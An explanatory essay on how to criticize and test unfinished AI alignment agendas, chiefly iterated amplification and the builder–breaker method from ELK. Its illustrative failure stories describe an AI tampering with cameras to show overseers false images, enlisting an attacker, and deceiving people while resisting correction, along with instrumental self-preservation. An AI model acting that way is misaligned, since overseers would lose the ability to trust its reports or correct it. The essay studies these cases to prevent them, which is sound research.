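# How to criticize and test AI alignment research agendas that are not yet fully specified

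## What an unfinished agenda claims, and what could count against it

AI alignment research aims to make AI systems do what their builders and users intend, including future systems that may become more capable than those people. Much of its output consists of research agendas, each of which has a goal, a set of bets about how to reach it, and a list of sub-problems, some of which have no proposed solution yet.

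The agendas have gaps mainly because researchers were writing about AI systems that did not yet exist. They could only guess how developers would train those systems or how the systems would go wrong. They published plans with missing steps because waiting for the details might have meant starting too late.

The agendas vary widely. In iterated amplification, a human helped by copies of an AI produces the training signal for the next, stronger AI. In debate, two AIs argue for opposite answers before a weaker judge. Eliciting latent knowledge (ELK) is the problem of training a model to report what it knows when humans cannot check the answer. The Alignment Research Center (ARC), founded by Paul Christiano in 2021, works on ELK and on heuristic explanations, which are formal arguments, weaker than proofs, for why a neural network behaves as it does. In work on weak supervision, researchers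 train strong models with help from weaker teachers, as a stand-in for humans teaching an AI that knows more than they do. Agent foundations is mathematical and philosophical work on what an ideal reasoning agent is and how to make one safe.

Nobody can run an unfinished agenda from start to finish to see the outcome. A critic can still challenge a component, meaning a separable part of the agenda: an assumption, an algorithm, a definition, or the link from a result to safety.

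### Four claims in one plan

An invented agenda, the summary plan, illustrates this. Its goal is to let people safely use AI-written programs that are too long for anyone to read. Its bet is that a model can describe each part of a program in plain English, and that a human reviewer who reads the descriptions will catch anything harmful. One sub-problem, how to train a model to describe code honestly, is still unsolved.

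Anyone who puts forward the summary plan is claiming at least four things.

The first claim is that the problem matters, because people will come to depend on programs they cannot read and some of those programs will do serious harm. Empirical evidence could count against this. For example, ordinary software testing might already catch the harmful programs, or programmers might find it easy to keep AI-written code short.

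Another claim is that the method would solve the problem if all its parts worked. A critic can challenge this claim without running an experiment. Suppose every part of a program is harmless on its own, and the model describes each part honestly, but the parts do damage when they run together. A reviewer who reads only those descriptions would approve the program. This is a counterexample, meaning a described situation that is consistent with what is known and in which the proposal behaves badly. It counts against the plan even if someone solves the honesty problem.

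A plan can be sound and still be useless, because the authors also claim that developers can build it at acceptable cost. Here the relevant evidence is measurement, or a mathematical argument about how costs grow. If reviewers need longer for the descriptions than they would have needed for the code, the plan is dead in practice. (The authors do have to say what "acceptable" means, ideally before anyone measures.)

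The last claim is that partial results lead towards the goal. Suppose researchers plant faults in 100 short programs, and reviewers who are given descriptions find 80 of them. A critic can argue that this doesn't show progress, because the result would have been the same if the plan were hopeless, since the model in the experiment had no motive to hide anything and the hard part was honesty under temptation. A falling success rate on longer programs would also count against the claim. Unfinished agendas depend on this claim more than on any other, because partial results are all they have, and they often leave it unstated.

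People talk past each other when they confuse the claim that a method works with the claim that the research is promising. One person describes a counterexample to the method, and the other replies with an encouraging experiment. The experiment may be good evidence that the research is promising, but the method still fails on the counterexample.

### Popper: say in advance what would change your mind

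The philosopher Karl Popper held that a scientific theory must be one that could be shown to be false. Popper (1957), in *Science*, traced the idea back to Vienna in 1919, when he was comparing Einstein's theory of gravitation with the psychological theories of Sigmund Freud and Alfred Adler. He once told Adler about a case that did not seem to fit Adler's theory, and Adler immediately explained it by feelings of inferiority, without having seen the child. Popper noticed that Adler's theory could explain any behavior this way. Under the theory, a man who pushes a child into the water to drown it feels inferior and needs to prove that he dares to commit a crime, and a man who dies trying to save the child also feels inferior and needs to prove that he dares to attempt the rescue.

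Einstein's theory made the risky prediction that stars close to the sun would look slightly displaced during an eclipse, which nobody had expected. If the photographs taken in 1919 had shown no displacement, they would have refuted the theory. Popper concluded that confirmations are easy to find and should count only when they come from a risky prediction. A claim is unfalsifiable if its holders would accept no result as evidence against it, and Popper considered this a fault.

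In a footnote, Popper added that criteria of refutation "have to be laid down beforehand". This part of his advice carries over most easily to an unfinished plan. Researchers cannot test the whole summary plan, but before the experiment with planted faults they can write down the detection rate at which they would give up on plain-English descriptions.

Popper was more lenient than his reputation suggests. He thought that nearly all scientific theories grew out of untestable myths, and that an untestable idea may be important as long as nobody claims empirical backing for it. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Karl Popper*, he also let scientists keep a theory after a bad result and change an auxiliary assumption instead, provided the change aimed at new predictions that could fail.

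### Duhem and Quine: which part failed?

Testing even a finished theory involves a difficulty that gets worse when the theory is incomplete. Early in the twentieth century, the French physicist Pierre Duhem pointed out in *Physical Theory and Experiment* that nobody tests a hypothesis alone. One of his examples concerns polarized light. F. E. Neumann had assumed that the vibrations in a polarized ray run parallel to the plane of polarization. Otto Wiener worked out that, if so, a certain arrangement of beams should produce alternating dark and light bands. He set it up, saw no such bands, and concluded that Neumann was wrong.

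But Wiener's prediction also depended on other assumptions, including that the average kinetic energy of the vibration measures the brightness of the light. Henri Poincaré showed that one could keep Neumann's hypothesis by assuming that potential energy measures brightness instead. A failed prediction shows a physicist that at least one of the assumptions behind it is false, but not which one. Duhem compared the physicist to a doctor, who has to guess the seat of an illness from its effects on the whole body, rather than a watchmaker, who can take a watch apart and inspect each wheel.

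The philosopher W. V. Quine took the point much further in *Two Dogmas of Empiricism* (1951). He argued that our statements about the world face experience "only as a corporate body", and that one can hold on to any statement by making drastic enough changes elsewhere. Philosophers now call the combined claim the Duhem–Quine thesis.

Suppose the reviewers had found only 30 of the 100 planted faults. The authors could honestly blame poor descriptions, badly trained reviewers, an unfair choice of faults, or the core bet itself. But in an unfinished agenda, part of what is being tested has never been written down, so the authors can fill it in after seeing the result. A free variable is a detail that a proposal leaves open and that its defenders can set differently in answer to different objections.

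The summary plan uses a second model to check the first model's descriptions, but it doesn't specify how that checker is trained. When a critic objects to the cost, the researchers answer that the checker can be a second copy of the same model, since copies are cheap. When another critic worries that two copies will deceive the reviewer in the same way, they answer that developers should train the checker separately, on different data. Each answer is reasonable, but no single version of the plan can use both. A critic should therefore ask the researchers to choose one kind of checker and keep it fixed while the critic goes through all the objections.

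### Lakatos: what a good patch looks like

If authors can always patch an agenda, critics need to know which patches are respectable. The philosopher Imre Lakatos gave the most useful answer in *Criticism and the Methodology of Scientific Research Programmes* (1968), which judges whole series of theories, called research programmes. Each programme has a hard core that its followers have decided not to give up, and a protective belt of auxiliary hypotheses that they blame when a prediction fails.

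Lakatos used to tell his students a story about an imaginary planet that strays from its predicted path. A Newtonian astronomer keeps Newton's theory and proposes that an unknown smaller planet is pulling on the first one. He calculates where it must be and has a bigger telescope built to look for it. When the telescope finds nothing, he proposes that a cloud of cosmic dust hides the planet, calculates where the cloud must be, and sends up a satellite. If the satellite finds no cloud, he questions the theory behind its instruments. Lakatos meant this as a picture of good science because each excuse gave astronomers something new to look for in a definite place, even if the story sounds like a parody of a man who cannot admit defeat.

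Lakatos calls a research programme progressive if each new version has more empirical content than the last, meaning that it rules out more possible observations, and if some of the extra content turns out to be right at least now and then. He calls it degenerating if the new versions only accommodate known problems. The worst kind of patch only changes the meaning of a word.

A critic of the summary plan objects that a deceptive model will write a false description of the harmful part. The plan's proponents might reply that by "description" they always meant a faithful description. This removes the objection but leaves little of the plan, because it assumes what the plan was supposed to achieve. The reply would not change the result of any experiment.

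Or they might commit to the separately trained checker. Both models describe every program, and the reviewer rejects any program on which the two descriptions conflict. This proposal can be tested. Engineers take 200 programs, plant faults in half of them, and train the first model to conceal those faults. If the checker works, the descriptions should conflict much more often on the 100 faulty programs than on the 100 clean ones. If they conflict about equally often, the checker has failed. The proposal also adds a new assumption that a critic can challenge next, that the two models will not learn the same evasions.

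Criticism can improve an agenda that was too vague to refute. Lakatos wrote, "Criticism does not assume a fully articulated deductive structure: it creates it." He also defended working with versions of a theory that everyone knows to be false. Newton began with a single point-like planet going round a fixed sun, which contradicted his own third law of motion. Refuting that model would have been a waste of time, because Newton already meant to replace it and knew roughly how. Researchers can fairly claim the same indulgence for a crude first version of an alignment agenda if they too can say what comes next.

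In his radio talk *Science and Pseudoscience*, Lakatos (1973) said that critics should treat "budding programmes" leniently, since they may take decades to get off the ground, and that there is no refutation without a better theory. Neither piece of advice transfers well to safety. An agenda meant for a particular technology has a deadline, and decades may be too long. A plan that fails in a realistic case is also unsafe to rely on even if nobody has a better one, just as an inspector may close a bridge without designing its replacement. The second piece of advice makes more sense for a researcher deciding what to work on next, who has to compare rival agendas.

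### "Always" and "probably"

How much damage a counterexample does depends on how strong the claim was. "Reviewers using the summary plan always catch a harmful program" is a universal claim, and in logic one missed program refutes it. (Establishing that the program really was harmful, and that the reviewer really followed the plan, may take more work. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Karl Popper*, Popper himself held that in practice a single conflicting case never suffices.)

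"Reviewers will probably catch a harmful program" is a claim about probability, so a single miss doesn't refute it. If the claimed detection rate is 99%, we should expect about one miss in 100 harmful programs. Ten misses would be strong evidence against the claim. If the true rate were 99% and the cases were independent, ten or more misses would occur less than once in ten million such trials. To challenge a claim like this, a critic needs either a failure rate or a reason to think that the bad case is typical of what developers will meet.

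A claim that a method will probably work is safe against rare counterexamples only while nothing is selecting for them. An AI that wants a harmful program to pass review may search for the one kind of program that reviewers miss, so a hole that affects one in a million random programs may affect most of the ones that matter. "Probably" is also harder to interpret when the claim is about a whole agenda, because there is only one future and no success rate to measure. Christiano's builder–breaker game, in which one side proposes a method and the other describes a case where it fails, avoids this problem by deliberately treating a single counterexample as enough to reject the method.

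### Curing a disease before it appears

Popper's example of a test was an eclipse, and Lakatos's favourite example of a triumphant prediction was the return of Halley's comet. Both events eventually occurred and could be observed. In *On Solving Problems Before They Appear*, the alignment researcher Adam Shimi argued that researchers did not yet have this advantage with human-level AI. He compared their task to curing a disease that does not exist yet, with no patients to examine and no way to see whether a drug works. In that position, checking a model against the world, as scientists do, and trying things and fixing what breaks, as engineers do, both lose their usual guarantees. There might also be only one chance to get it right.

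Shimi thought that methods from science and engineering have no automatic priority in alignment, and that researchers should use every way of producing knowledge they can, including experiments, and spell out which one they are using. He blamed a lot of bad criticism on researchers' failure to spell this out. Without checking whether the argument holds, some people assume that work is valuable for alignment because it involves machine learning experiments, while others dismiss an experiment solely because it uses current technology, or an essay because it contains no formal model.

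The premise is weaker now than when Shimi wrote, because researchers can experiment on AI systems that are far more capable than any he had available and much more like the ones he was worried about. But applying results from systems that people can check to systems that they cannot still requires an inference, which anyone proposing an agenda has to defend.

Shimi's worked examples borrow from theoretical computer science and are a good guide to what a criticism has to address. One concerns the philosopher Nick Bostrom's thesis that a wide range of goals would lead an AI to seek the same intermediate ends, such as acquiring resources or preserving itself. Alex Turner and colleagues formalized this by taking a goal and shuffling which states of the world carry which rewards. They proved that, in environments with certain symmetries, most of the shuffled versions favour such behaviour. Producing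 one harmless goal doesn't refute this, because the claim isn't about every goal. Shimi suggested two stronger objections. Developers might choose goals in a way that picks out the rare harmless ones, or they might choose from a smaller set in which harmless goals are common.

Bostrom's orthogonality thesis holds that an AI's competence does not determine its goals. Bostrom conceded that the thesis, taken literally, has exceptions, because some goals may require a minimum level of competence. Shimi thought these exceptions hardly matter. Alignment researchers use the thesis to rebut the argument that a sufficiently competent AI will come to share human values because it is competent. To undermine that use of the thesis, a critic has to show that the argument works.

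## Iterated amplification: objecting to a scheme whose details are open

Developers usually train an AI system by scoring its work or by showing it good examples. Neither is possible when nobody can tell good work from bad. Christiano, Shlegeris and Amodei (2018), in *Supervising strong learners by amplifying weak experts*, give the example of choosing between two designs for a city's transit system. People's judgments of the designs may be far from the best answer, and measuring the results would take ten years. Iterated amplification is Paul Christiano's proposal for getting a training signal for such tasks.

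It involves a human, H, and an AI assistant, A[n], where n is the number of training rounds so far. One round goes like this:

1. H takes a question that is too hard to answer alone, such as which transit design is better, and splits it into smaller ones. Which design costs more? Which serves more people? What could go wrong with each?
2. H gives each smaller question to a separate copy of A[n], reads the answers, and combines them into an answer to the original question. The team of H and the copies is called Amplify(H, A[n]).
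3. Developers train a new assistant, A[n+1], to give the team's answer directly, without the team. This step is distillation.
4. H starts again with copies of A[n+1], which can handle harder questions.

If all goes well, the assistant eventually approximates the work of a very large team. Suppose H always consults two copies of the current assistant, and the first assistant is useless. One round of training then gives an assistant that imitates H alone, and two rounds give one that imitates a team of three. After n rounds the team has 2ⁿ − 1 members, or 1,023 after ten rounds and over a million after twenty. Nobody has to assemble that team, because each round adds only one layer.

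*Iterated Distillation and Amplification* (Ajeya Cotra, 2018) compares the scheme to AlphaGo Zero, a program that taught itself the board game Go. Its neural network suggests moves, a slow search consults the network many times to find better moves, and the network then learns to suggest those. But the rules of Go determine who won, whereas in iterated amplification nothing outside the team defines a good answer. The goal is defined only by how H splits questions and combines answers.

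### What the 2018 version left open

Cotra called the scheme a template with "slots" for amplification and distillation that nobody had fully specified. She listed three conditions the scheme needs, though they might not be enough: distillation must not introduce bad motives or lose anything important that H values, amplification must not introduce bad motives, and at least some people, given enough time and helpers, must be able to solve any problem that an arbitrarily intelligent system could solve. She left the cost of training open.

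Sympathetic accounts filled in the open details differently. In Cotra's version, the first assistant is already nearly as capable as a human, while in the 2018 paper it starts by answering at random. Cotra argues that distillation can be safe if it uses narrow training methods, such as imitation, that add no new behavior. Alex Zhu's *Paul's research agenda FAQ*, which Christiano endorsed as a reasonable account of his views, says it is a common misconception that the scheme relies on imitation throughout. According to Zhu, most of the safety comes from rewarding the assistant for behavior its overseers approve of and from questioning it closely about its reasoning. In 2020, *My Understanding of Paul Christiano's Iterated Amplification AI Safety Research Agenda* said people outside the work were still often confused about what the agenda was.

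### Answers that pull against each other

The best-known criticism is Eliezer Yudkowsky's *Challenges to Christiano's capability amplification proposal* (2018), which includes Christiano's replies. Yudkowsky, a researcher at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), complained that the proposal had free variables. When he raised an objection, Christiano's answer would deal with it but seem to make another difficulty worse. Yudkowsky could not find "any concrete setup and consistent simultaneous setting of the variables" under which the whole scheme worked. He admitted that he might be attacking a straw man, since he was not sure what Christiano had in mind.

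The clearest case concerns how closely the assistant copies H. An exact copy of a trustworthy person would be as trustworthy as the person, which answers the worry that training might produce something with bad motives. But Yudkowsky objected that exact copying would take a great deal of computing power, and he understood Christiano to reply that the copy could be imperfect. An imperfect copy would take less, but it is again unclear whether anyone can trust it.

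Christiano called the difficulties legitimate and largely agreed with Yudkowsky's description of them, but disagreed with Yudkowsky's description of his current views. He added that rival approaches would face the same difficulties and that he was making steady progress. Those are reasons to think the research is promising, but they don't show that the method works, so the individual objections still needed answers.

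### Well-meaning parts

The philosopher John Searle imagined a man who knows no Chinese but follows written rules for manipulating Chinese characters, so that the room he sits in gives fluent answers. Unlike Searle, Yudkowsky took the story to show that if the room understands Chinese and the man doesn't, the man can't make the room's restaurant orders reflect his own taste in food. Christiano had once described to him a version of amplification in which people work for a single day each, pass messages to one another, and never see the whole. Yudkowsky called this a "Chinese Room Bureaucracy", which could do harm even if good people staffed it.

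In a more everyday example from Zhu, an operator wants YouTube to make more money. One group of assistants suggests increasing the number of views. A second group, which doesn't know what the views are for, increases them by counting each one three times.

Christiano replied that he had never relied on good parts making a good whole. He thinks systems go wrong because some optimization process, a search for whatever scores best, pushes them to. His plan was to build weak agents that contain no harmful optimization, combine them without adding any, and repeat. When a commenter accused him of claiming to have removed the pressure towards bad behavior, he answered that he had been stating a goal. He also granted that well-meaning agents can together carry out a harmful search, which would leave the scheme with its original problem.

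This replaces a plainly false assumption with one that might be true. But neither man offered a way to recognize harmful optimization in a team's work, so no experiment could have shown that it was absent. Zhu's FAQ still lists how alignment survives amplification as an open question.

### Can a day's work add up?

Yudkowsky also doubted that the team would be clever enough. He imagined copies of an agent that knows arithmetic and can learn algebra by the end of its only day of life. He asked how a long series of them would invent Hessian-free optimization, a technique for training neural networks that uses second-derivative information. He chose this example because no everyday metaphor would explain the technique well enough to someone who didn't know calculus. He suspected that the agents could invent it only by carrying out by rote the steps of a larger AI that they didn't understand,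 in which case their good intentions wouldn't affect what that AI did.

Here Christiano offered to "actually run the experiment". Inventing algorithms was far beyond the machine learning of 2018, so he asked on which easier tasks Yudkowsky expected the scheme to fail. In the comments, Christiano said he thought there was a good chance that people with moderate training could break such a task into tiny pieces without working by rote, and he was optimistic about seeing good demonstrations within one or two years. For hard tasks, he expected either partial automation with machine learning or a procedure in which people leave parts of the reasoning as stubs and fill in only those that a challenger picks.

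That forecast was his most testable claim in the exchange, and it did not come true. When someone asked two years later, Christiano acknowledged that the demonstrations had not appeared. He reported reasonable progress on easier problems, though much slower than he had hoped, and invited people to check again in a year and count a lack of improvement as further evidence. He said he had changed his mind mostly about people, institutions and getting things done. This is Duhem's problem again, because the missed forecast might mean that hard thinking doesn't break into small pieces, or only that the research went slowly.

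Other comments came closer to a precise test. One participant asked whether 100,000 scientists, thinking for a week each in turn, would fail to match one scientist thinking for a year. A skeptic conceded that they might well match him, but doubted that ten million scientists with ten minutes each could match one scientist with a week, because ten minutes is too short to absorb what the others have found. So the disagreement lay somewhere between ten minutes and a week, and people can run experiments with periods of that length.

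In experiments published in October 2018, Christiano and colleagues addressed a different worry, that an assistant learning from a team made up largely of its own copies might make no progress. They trained such an assistant on five kinds of puzzle. In one, the assistant is given a rule for shuffling 64 items and has to say where an item ends up after many shuffles. To find its position after 2k shuffles, one can ask where it is after k shuffles and then where k more would take it from there. The assistant learned almost as fast as a model trained on the correct answers, using about twice the computation per question. It needed only between 6,000 and 24,000 calls to a procedure that showed how to split questions and combine the results, while the conventional model needed tens of millions of correct answers.

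But that procedure was a hand-written program standing in for H. Yudkowsky doubted that people could split up hard problems, and here the programmers had done the splitting in advance. The paper acknowledges that the experiments "don't shed any light on whether humans can decompose interesting real world tasks". OpenAI, where the work took place, explained that using a human would have introduced complications and that it planned to use one later.

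### Copies with mistakes in them

Yudkowsky was most interested in the scheme's use of exact imitation, because of what he calls the X-and-only-X problem. Suppose developers train an AI to write a program that solves a Rubik's Cube. They can run the program to confirm that it solves the cube, but it is much harder to confirm that it does nothing else, such as manipulating the computer's memory to emit mobile phone signals. An exact imitation of an honest programmer would write only what the programmer would have written.

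Imitating someone perfectly takes more ability than outdoing them. For example, a Go program that could convince a scholar it was the nineteenth-century master Shusaku would be harder to build than one that could beat Shusaku. Anyone who could build a perfect imitation of a person would therefore already have a dangerously powerful AI. Whether an imperfect imitation is safe depends on the kind of error it makes. Yudkowsky was happy with a copy of Christiano that was five IQ points duller and otherwise the same, but not with one that merely passed for human, since it might do any harm that a human inspector would miss.

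Christiano agreed that perfect imitation was implausible and said he was not counting on it. He was relying on two other things. The first was informed oversight, in which a smarter overseer looks into a weaker agent's thinking and spots hidden purposes. The second was a set of methods for finding in advance the situations in which an agent would behave badly, or showing that none exist. He considered both problems hard, and wrote that if someone convinced him either was impossible, he would be largely convinced that he was doomed.

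He did say what would refute his proposal, but a critic would have to prove a limit on techniques that nobody had yet worked out. A reader who had thought the scheme's safety came from imitation now had to assess two unsolved problems instead.

Yudkowsky was more definite about how much computation and human time such a scheme could require. He recalled an earlier idea in which developers train a million different AIs to predict what a human would do, hope that at least one is honest, and check their disagreements against a real person. He estimated that weeding out the dishonest ones would take at least 14 million checks, each requiring a person to think for a day, or about 38,000 years of human thought in total. Developers would also have to run a million AIs instead of one. Yudkowsky was unsure of his calculation, and Christiano thought that better mathematics could cut the number of checks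 enormously. Christiano had suggested the million predictors as one possible approach and had since become pessimistic about it. He agreed that a millionfold slowdown would be fatal and thought that even a tenfold one almost certainly would be. Yudkowsky would have tolerated a slowdown of about twentyfold, so Christiano had set himself a stricter limit, and engineers can measure whether a system meets it.

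### One setting for every objection

Yudkowsky ended by listing what he would have to believe before taking a practical interest in the scheme. He let D stand for the amount of imperfection allowed in the copies. He would have to believe that developers can build copies with imperfection D before someone else's AI causes a catastrophe, that those copies keep the good character of the original, and that a team of them is capable enough to matter at a bearable cost. D has to be the same throughout, so a defender can't assume a small D when discussing character and a large one when discussing cost.

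The table below applies the same test to three settings that came up in the exchange.

| Objection | Exact copies, working a day each | Exact copies, working for years | Rough copies, working a day each, with a stronger AI inspecting them |
|---|---|---|---|
| Do the copies keep the person's good intentions? | Yes | Yes | Only if inspection works, which is unsolved |
| Can the team reach deep insights and understand them? | Disputed | Probably | Disputed |
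| Can developers collect enough examples of people at work? | Probably | No | Probably |
| Can developers build the copies without already having a dangerous AI? | No | No | Disputed |

A critic who demands one consistent setting wants a column without a "no". The first two columns each contain at least one. Christiano's replies match the third, which has none but is mostly unsettled. If he keeps to that setting, he has answered the charge of inconsistency, and the remaining complaint is that the scheme is unfinished.

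The demand is fair when someone claims a scheme would work, or when a defender has used different settings to answer different objections. It would be unfair to require a column full of "yes" before research begins, and Yudkowsky didn't. He said he couldn't point to a MIRI paper that would align an AI either, and he recommended giving Christiano as much money as he could use. But he also thought the scheme fundamentally could not produce a safe, powerful AI unless its builders already had a safe superintelligence. To establish that, he would need to show that every possible column contains a "no", and an unsettled column doesn't show this. His argument about imitation makes it plausible that every column does, but doesn't prove it.

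### Armstrong: aligned for which tasks?

Stuart Armstrong, another alignment researcher, objected to the idea of "preserving" alignment. A spam filter is harmless as long as it can't influence who sends or receives messages, but each new assistant in Christiano's scheme takes on bigger tasks and has more ways to act than the last. Even if A[n+1] is safe when it does A[n]'s job with A[n]'s powers, it may not be safe in its own job. Armstrong also pointed out that H relies on the assistants for summaries and forecasts. If H accepts the first plan that looks good, training will favour whichever assistants are quickest at pleasing H.

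A commenter replied that Cotra's article, Armstrong's main source, unfortunately doesn't mention corrigibility. Corrigibility is a disposition to help users and keep them in control, and Christiano expected it to survive small errors better than a detailed copy of someone's values would. Zhu reports that Christiano would be far more pessimistic about the whole agenda if corrigibility turned out to be fragile or impossible to learn safely. Researchers can partly test this by training a corrigible assistant and checking whether it becomes less corrigible over repeated rounds.

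### The failure story Christiano told himself

Christiano himself developed the objection that did most to move him on to other algorithms. *Inaccessible Information* (Christiano, 2020) starts with a model that predicts what a woman called Alice will say next. People can check the prediction by waiting for her to speak. The model may also have inferred what Alice is thinking, but people can't check that. Information is inaccessible if people can't check it directly and training a model on things they can check would not lead it to report the information correctly.

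In *My research methodology* (2021), Christiano turned this into a failure story about amplification. An AI trains on a lot of video. Its training process tries many possible models of the physical world and keeps one that predicts well. That model also predicts what happens off camera, such as what code is running on a computer, and those predictions are commercially valuable. The search that found the model was far bigger than any computation the AI does to answer a question, and it produced too many intermediate results for the AI to memorize. H and the assistants seem to have no way to divide that search among themselves, so they never learn everything the model contains.

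If they then refuse to use the model, less careful competitors overtake them. If they use it, it may lead them to a plan in which computers out of view tamper with the cameras to show H false but pleasing images, and nobody on the team can tell.

Yudkowsky had asked whether small steps of reasoning can add up to a deep insight. The failure in Christiano's story comes from learning from data, and it would be a problem even for a team that could reason its way to any theorem. Under Christiano's method, one plausible failure story is enough to reject an algorithm, so he did not argue that events would go this way.

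In the comments, the researcher Rohin Shah recalled that people had raised the underlying objection years earlier, when they asked how amplification could translate between two languages if each person on the team knew only one of them. He asked what had turned this into a reason to look for a new algorithm. Christiano replied that he had probably always been able to tell some story about how the scheme might fail. In 2016 he hoped that learning from data could itself happen inside the team. Until the middle of 2017 he thought it plausible that something like iterated amplification would work without too many big changes. By early 2018 he believed that it needed more fundamental ingredients.

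So he had reached that view by about the time he answered Yudkowsky, and before the puzzle experiments came out. Outsiders would have found this hard to see, and he described his later articles as largely an effort to catch up in public. Even in 2020 he wrote that *Inaccessible Information* did not reflect growing pessimism about amplification, and a month later he published a different algorithm. When Wei Dai, a frequent critic of the scheme, asked him about this, he said the article had only clarified hard cases he had described a year and a half earlier.

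In Christiano's new approach, imitative generalization, developers search for models of the world that H can understand with help, so that the team has the information the AI has. He saw no clean line between making big changes to an algorithm and replacing it. So a critic can say that the 2018 scheme fails by its author's own standard, and a supporter can reply that a modified version is still viable. They now have a specific case to argue over, because anyone proposing a modified version has to explain how the team would find out that someone had tampered with the cameras.

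## The builder–breaker game: its rules and its limits

In *My research methodology*, Christiano alternates between thinking of an algorithm and thinking of a story about how it fails, and he rejects the algorithm if he finds one plausible story. At the end of the same year, *Eliciting latent knowledge* (Christiano, Cotra and Xu, 2021) presented this method as a game between a builder and a breaker, with rules that other researchers could follow.

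### How a round goes

Christiano mainly wants to rule out an AI that strategically deceives people and resists their attempts to correct it. He calls such an AI egregiously misaligned. The ELK version of the game has a narrower target. A model has learned to predict what cameras will show, and developers add a second part, the reporter, which they train to answer questions about what the model knows. A round has five steps:

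1. The builder proposes a way to train the reporter.
2. The breaker describes a test case, meaning a possible world in which the method might fail, including how the model thinks.
3. The builder describes what a good reporter would do in that world.
4. The breaker describes a bad reporter that the same training could produce instead.
5. The builder can argue that the breaker's scenario is implausible, either by asking for details until a contradiction turns up or by showing that training would find the good reporter after all.

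If the builder wins the argument, the breaker has to propose another test case. If the breaker wins, the builder needs a new method. Often the players go back to step 3 first, so the builder can revise the description of the good reporter, perhaps with ideas from the bad one.

The breaker has to describe a clear mistake, in which the model understands the question but gives a plainly wrong answer that it knows is wrong. If a thief steals a diamond and leaves a fake, "The diamond is still here" is plainly wrong. If the thief replaces the diamond's atoms one at a time over many years, the answer is debatable, and the breaker should look for a clearer case.

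The builder's method must also be competitive with an unaligned benchmark, the AI that developers would train if they took no precautions. In the ELK game, the modified model must take about as much computation to train, run about as fast, and do its original job about as well. Without this rule, the builder could win by having a thousand experts spend a year on every answer. Christiano rejects an algorithm if he can tell a story in which it is either egregiously misaligned or uncompetitive.

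A commenter on Christiano's essay pointed out that programmers use much the same loop to generate software automatically. They want a program that works on every input, but they test each candidate only on a short list of inputs that broke earlier candidates. When a candidate passes, they search for a new input that breaks it and add that to the list. The builder's list of old failure stories works like this list of inputs, since a new method has to survive all of them. But a programmer can sometimes confirm that no breaking input is left, whereas when the breaker in an alignment game finds nothing, the players learn only that this breaker can't think of another failure story.

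The research can end in two ways. The builder may find a precise algorithm that nobody can break on paper, and the next step is then to build it and run experiments. Or every algorithm may look doomed, and the failure stories may combine into one hard case that explains why. Christiano counts this second outcome as a victory too, because it would show where the difficulty lies and what extra facts about the world a working method would have to rely on.

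When he is stuck, he also allows himself to add an assumption about the world and discard every story that violates it. This could become the kind of patch that Lakatos disliked, but at least the assumption is stated and a critic can challenge it.

### What happens to vague proposals

The game addresses Yudkowsky's complaint about free variables by making vagueness an advantage for the breaker. A builder usually starts with a loose idea, such as training the reporter only on cases that people feel sure about, which could become many different training methods. The breaker tries to defeat all of them with one story. In the earlier table of settings for amplification, this would mean showing that every possible column contains a "no". The builder has to start choosing details only if the breaker fails.

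Failure stories are vague too, so both players must be able to make their claims more precise when asked. Christiano and colleagues compare this to a mathematician leaving a proof informal, believing that someone could formalize it. If the breaker can't make a story more precise, the players have trusted their intuitions too far.

*My research methodology* gives an example based on a simple way to train an AI. The AI predicts the video that each of its possible plans would lead to, people rate the videos, and the AI carries out the plan it expects them to like best. In the failure story, as in the one about amplification, it picks a plan that hacks the cameras. A skeptic can ask how it would do this and why hacking would improve its rating. Perhaps the AI changes some configuration files in a way that opens security holes nobody understands, and sends an innocent-looking email that enlists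 an outside attacker. Hacking might improve its rating if its job was to design a computing cluster and the attacker corrupts the benchmarks that developers use to judge the design. Each new detail could contradict the rest of the story or something we know about the world.

Some precise stories don't count either. For example, a reporter might answer every question correctly unless the year is 2022, when it answers "banana". Christiano and his co-authors set such cases aside because they expect ordinary techniques for discouraging needlessly complicated models to prevent them.

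### A failure story that failed

The builder can also show that the breaker is mistaken. Christiano gives an example in which he played both sides to test imitative generalization, which he intended as a fix for amplification.

In this method, developers search for a description of the world that people can understand. Call a candidate description z. A simple way to score it is

score(z) = log P(z) + log P(data | z)

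where P(z) is how probable people find the description before they look at the data, and P(data | z) is how probable the data would seem to someone who believed it. Since nobody has time to read millions of candidates, developers train a model to predict how people would use each one. They hope to end up with a description that lets people predict the video and also work out whether someone has hacked the camera.

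In Christiano's failure story, the winning description is about atoms. It includes instructions for reading the video file off the atoms of the computer that stores it, so a person who follows them predicts every pixel. But the description doesn't identify which atoms make up a camera, a burglar or a human being.

Suppose we add a true statement about which atoms make up the camera. If people give that statement a probability of one in eight, the first term of the score falls by log 8. The second term stays the same, because the predictions were already as good as they could be. The search therefore selects the description without the statement, and people can't tell whether the camera's images are accurate.

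Christiano then took the builder's role and found that the story was impossible. The AI would have to simulate the world atom by atom, including the computer running the simulation, so that computer would have to simulate itself in full detail. Under the rules, the story therefore no longer counted against imitative generalization.

An AI that can't track every atom has to use shortcuts for some parts of the world, but its concepts could still be lower-level than ours, or simple and alien. People would then face the same problem, because the best description for predicting video might not include anything they care about. Christiano decided that this version of the problem could probably happen, and went back to improving or replacing the method.

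The repair is reasonable, but it makes the story harder to test. The first story could be refuted because it specified atoms. Nobody has said what the "simple and alien" concepts are, so it is much harder to show that they lead to a contradiction. Christiano and his co-authors later partly fixed this with a worked example in the Game of Life, a grid of cells that switch on and off by fixed rules, where the low-level world can be described far more exactly.

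Another reader of *My research methodology* still doubted that the story ends in disaster. The reader argued that people should notice if they can't use the description to predict anything they care about, and can then send the AI back to search again. I think the method would still fail, but for a different reason. Careful people would avoid the deception, but they would have no usable model, so the method would be uncompetitive. Searching again helps only if the new search rewards statements about cameras and people, which the score above doesn't do.

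### Why insist on the worst case?

Most ideas for preventing egregious misalignment depend on facts about what neural networks learn and how that changes as the networks grow. Christiano would like a method that works however those facts turn out. He and his colleagues worry that a method that works on human-level AI could break soon afterwards, leaving no time to develop another.

He also thinks the harder target might be easier to work on. It usually takes less effort to think of one way an algorithm could fail than to find out how it behaves in practice, and a researcher can go through many ideas on paper in the time it takes to implement one. Toy cases are also enough to reject a method. In the comments on *Worst-case thinking in AI alignment*, one reader called the worst case the second-simplest assumption about a problem, after the assumption that the problem never comes up.

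Christiano guessed that there was a 25–50% chance of finding a method that nobody could break with a plausible story, despite the obvious objection that the task is impossible because every algorithm will fail in some conditions. He based this largely on intuition, including a sense that problems in mathematics and theoretical computer science often end in either a solution or a clear account of why there isn't one. He also thought there was perhaps a 50% chance that no big theoretical insight was coming and only empirical work would matter, so he wanted theoretical and empirical research to continue in parallel.

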